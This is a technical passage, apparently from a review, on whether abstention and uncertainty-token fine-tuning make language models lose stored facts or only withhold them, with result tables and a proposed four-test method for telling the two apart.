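But recall can decline steadily even when most of the answers are still recoverable. When Palit and colleagues taught OLMo 2 1B the manufacturers of real products, its recall of old facts kept falling even after it had learned every new one. Removing one direction from each weight update still restored most of the old facts. They suggest that training never reversed the shared shift because the shift kept helping the model guess the new answers. Abstention fine-tuning might have the same effect, since "I don't know" is the correct reply to every unknown question. Much of the forgetting in the models from Kaplan and colleagues could therefore be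 reversible too, but nobody appears to have tried this repair on them.

### Which abstention methods teach new facts?

The main version of R-Tuning keeps the correct answers to questions the model got wrong in its training data, so it teaches new facts and, on this evidence, could damage what the model already knows. Versions that replace those answers with refusals avoid this risk but are more likely to make the model withhold what it knows. Interference from new facts may also explain why the model that Yang and colleagues trained only on correct trivia answers got worse at easy questions.

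Kaplan and colleagues also tested ways to prevent the damage. The table shows accuracy after training on the mixture of known and unknown facts.

| Training method | Old facts in the test | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78% | 95% |
| Weight decay, best setting | 80% | 91% |
| Anchoring to earlier weights | 81% | 95% |
| Low-rank adaptation, best setting | 83% | 95% |
| Self-distillation | 91% | 93% |
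| Training the attention layers only | 93% | 1% |

Self-distillation penalises changes in the model's output probabilities relative to a copy from early in fine-tuning. It protected old facts much better than anchoring the weights did. Anchoring worked well in the artificial grammar because the damage there came from random drift that was unnecessary for learning. Here, the changes that store the new facts also cause the damage, so anchoring strong enough to prevent the damage also prevented much of the learning.

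An abstention method that doesn't need to teach facts can limit training to parts of the model that learn few of them. These experiments did not test whether a model can learn to abstain well that way.

### How much of a large drop is real loss?

*Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical exam questions and their explanations. The model then did much worse on trivia but kept its scores on other multiple-choice tests.

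| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| MMLU, non-medical subjects | 64.8% | 65.5% |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 65.0% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA, word overlap | 71.0% | 56.6% |

These tests cover different facts, so Chen and colleagues also asked about the same facts in both open and multiple-choice formats. The share of exact matches on open questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The correct answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking for the first word of its reply.

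They then examined 300 trivia questions that the starting model had answered correctly and the tuned model had apparently got wrong. In 232 of these (77.3%), the reply was in the wrong format or too long for an exact match. The other 68 included wrong names, acceptable answers that the scoring rejected, and refusals. When the prompt contained four worked examples, the tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly.

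That leaves about 30 answers that may have been lost. If the sample is typical and few wrong answers became right, they would account for about 2 points of the 21-point drop, or about 3% of the answers the starting model got right. The true figure may be lower, because the starting model might also have missed some of the 30 with the new prompt. It could be a little higher if some of the recovered answers were lucky guesses.

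The wrong names are the most likely cases of lost knowledge, since a longer or differently worded reply cannot explain them. But the fact could still be in the weights, with a competing name ranked only slightly higher, as in the Milan example. Multiple-choice scores do not settle this either, because a model may pick the right name from four options even after its memory has become too weak to produce that name without them.

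Exact-match scores can exaggerate forgetting even more in smaller models. Qwen2.5-3B's exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 30.6% to 1.0%, but its word-overlap score was still 13.6%, so many of its replies must have contained at least part of the answer. Its score on non-medical multiple-choice questions also rose slightly. Anyone who forces answers from an abstention-tuned model and scores them with a strict automatic grader could likewise overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

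### Training on an uncertainty token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, measured recall after a form of training closer to abstention fine-tuning. They added a token meaning "I don't know" to the model's vocabulary and trained it further on ordinary text. Whenever the model's most probable next token was wrong, the training target moved partly from the correct token to the new one. The share that moved was

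½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / probability of the model's top choice)

If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the top choice 0.4, the new token gets 37.5% of the target and the correct one keeps 62.5%. Since the correct token always keeps at least half, the model still learns the right answer while learning to express doubt. This should damage stored knowledge less than replacing the answer with a refusal.

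The next table gives the results for Mistral 7B as percentages of all questions. The control had the same further training without the new token. The last two columns are calculated from the reported scores.

| Question set | Correct, start | Correct, control | Correct, tuned | Wrong, tuned | Declined, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 48.1 | 48.8 | 40.6 | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| T-REx | 71.2 | 69.9 | 65.5 | 8.5 | 26.0 |
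| SQuAD | 45.8 | 48.0 | 44.3 | 17.2 | 38.5 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 35.2 | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

The control shows that the extra text did not cause the drops. Cohen and colleagues describe the drops as a small loss of encoded knowledge, but their measure does not distinguish a withheld answer from a lost one. On PopQA, the share of correct answers fell by 15 points, while only 5.7% of the tuned model's replies were wrong. The tuned model must therefore have withheld correct answers to at least 9.3% of the questions, more than a quarter of those the starting model answered correctly.

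In a manual check of 200 incorrect replies from the tuned Mistral model, the starting model had answered 18 of the questions (9%) correctly. At the average error rate across the five sets, this suggests that fine-tuning damaged the answers to about 1.2 in every 100 questions, or roughly 2% of those the starting model got right. This is a rough estimate because it is based on only 18 replies, and it excludes questions the tuned model declined with the new token. The 9% share rose in smaller models, to 13.5% of incorrect replies for one with 2.8 billion parameters and 18.5% for one with 70 million.

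The two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, suffered much clearer damage. Their predictions drifted towards giving every token the same probability, and at its worst point the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. Both partly recovered but remained well below their original performance. The new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the first updates extremely large. This unstable training, not learning when to abstain, damaged the models' general ability to predict text.

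### Newer measurements

Later work on the uncertainty token gives some reason to expect that the relevant information survives fine-tuning. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports that training with this token made it easier to predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be correct. However, the training may have created a new signal instead of preserving the old one.

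*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) compares putting the token after the answer, before it, or instead of it. Putting it after the answer worked best overall. This placement also makes damage much easier to measure, because the model writes an answer even when it is unsure, and researchers can grade that answer without a prompt that forces the model to answer.

For models that refuse outright, the results in *DeclineCraft* can be used to roughly separate accuracy lost to refusals from accuracy lost to worse answers. On answerable questions, the smaller Trust-Align model lost 26.4 points of accuracy and the larger lost 33.4. Refusals on questions the starting models had answered correctly account for 24.4 and 30.0 of those points, respectively. The rest, about a tenth of each drop or less, came from worse answers to questions the models still attempted. However, the models could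 also have lost some of the answers they refused to give. The same uncertainty applies to the trivia answers that disappeared when CRaFT followed safety training.

A drop in accuracy may also be temporary. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), models learned to refuse one of two copying tasks. Some also began refusing the other task, and their accuracy on it fell but recovered later in the same fine-tuning. Testing those models only at the low point would have made the damage look permanent.

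### How to recognise a lost answer

No single test can show that an answer is gone, because it can fail any one test for reasons other than loss. The case for loss is strong when an answer fails all four of the following tests.

| Test | Result that points to loss | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Wrong with several prompts that work on the starting model | Wrong format, strict grading or a prompt that disturbs recall |
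| Recognition | The correct answer no longer ranks above plausible wrong ones | A change in how the model handles multiple choice |
| Internal signals | Neither the starting model's probe nor a new one can pick out the answer | Information in a form the probe cannot read |
| Relearning | No faster than for similar facts the model never knew | A strong habit of refusing that training must first undo |

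The forced-answer test should let the model reason in writing before it answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes facts a model never stored from facts it stores but cannot access, some of which become accessible only when the model reasons first. A model that fails to name Parvanov's nationality immediately might still work it out by first recalling what office he held.

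The recognition test should include the wrong answer that the model now gives. If that answer is "Romania", a choice between Bulgaria, Peru, Japan and Kenya is too easy, because information about the region would be enough to pick Bulgaria. If the model still picks Bulgaria over Romania when given both, it has kept useful information about the correct answer even though it can't produce that answer unaided, so the loss would be partial at most.

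Relearning comes last because it changes the model and therefore requires a copy. It also works only for groups of facts, because the savings Zhou measured were far too small to support a conclusion about a single answer.

Suppose a tuned model withholds 200 known answers but gives 170 of them when forced to answer. Of the remaining 30, it recognises 18, and a probe can pick out 4 more. The other 8 may have been lost. If the starting model also fails these tests on 3 of the 200, the tuned model fails on only 5 more, or 2.5% of the withheld answers. Eight facts are too few for a useful relearning test, so the researcher would need to start with several thousand withheld answers to find out whether any had been lost.
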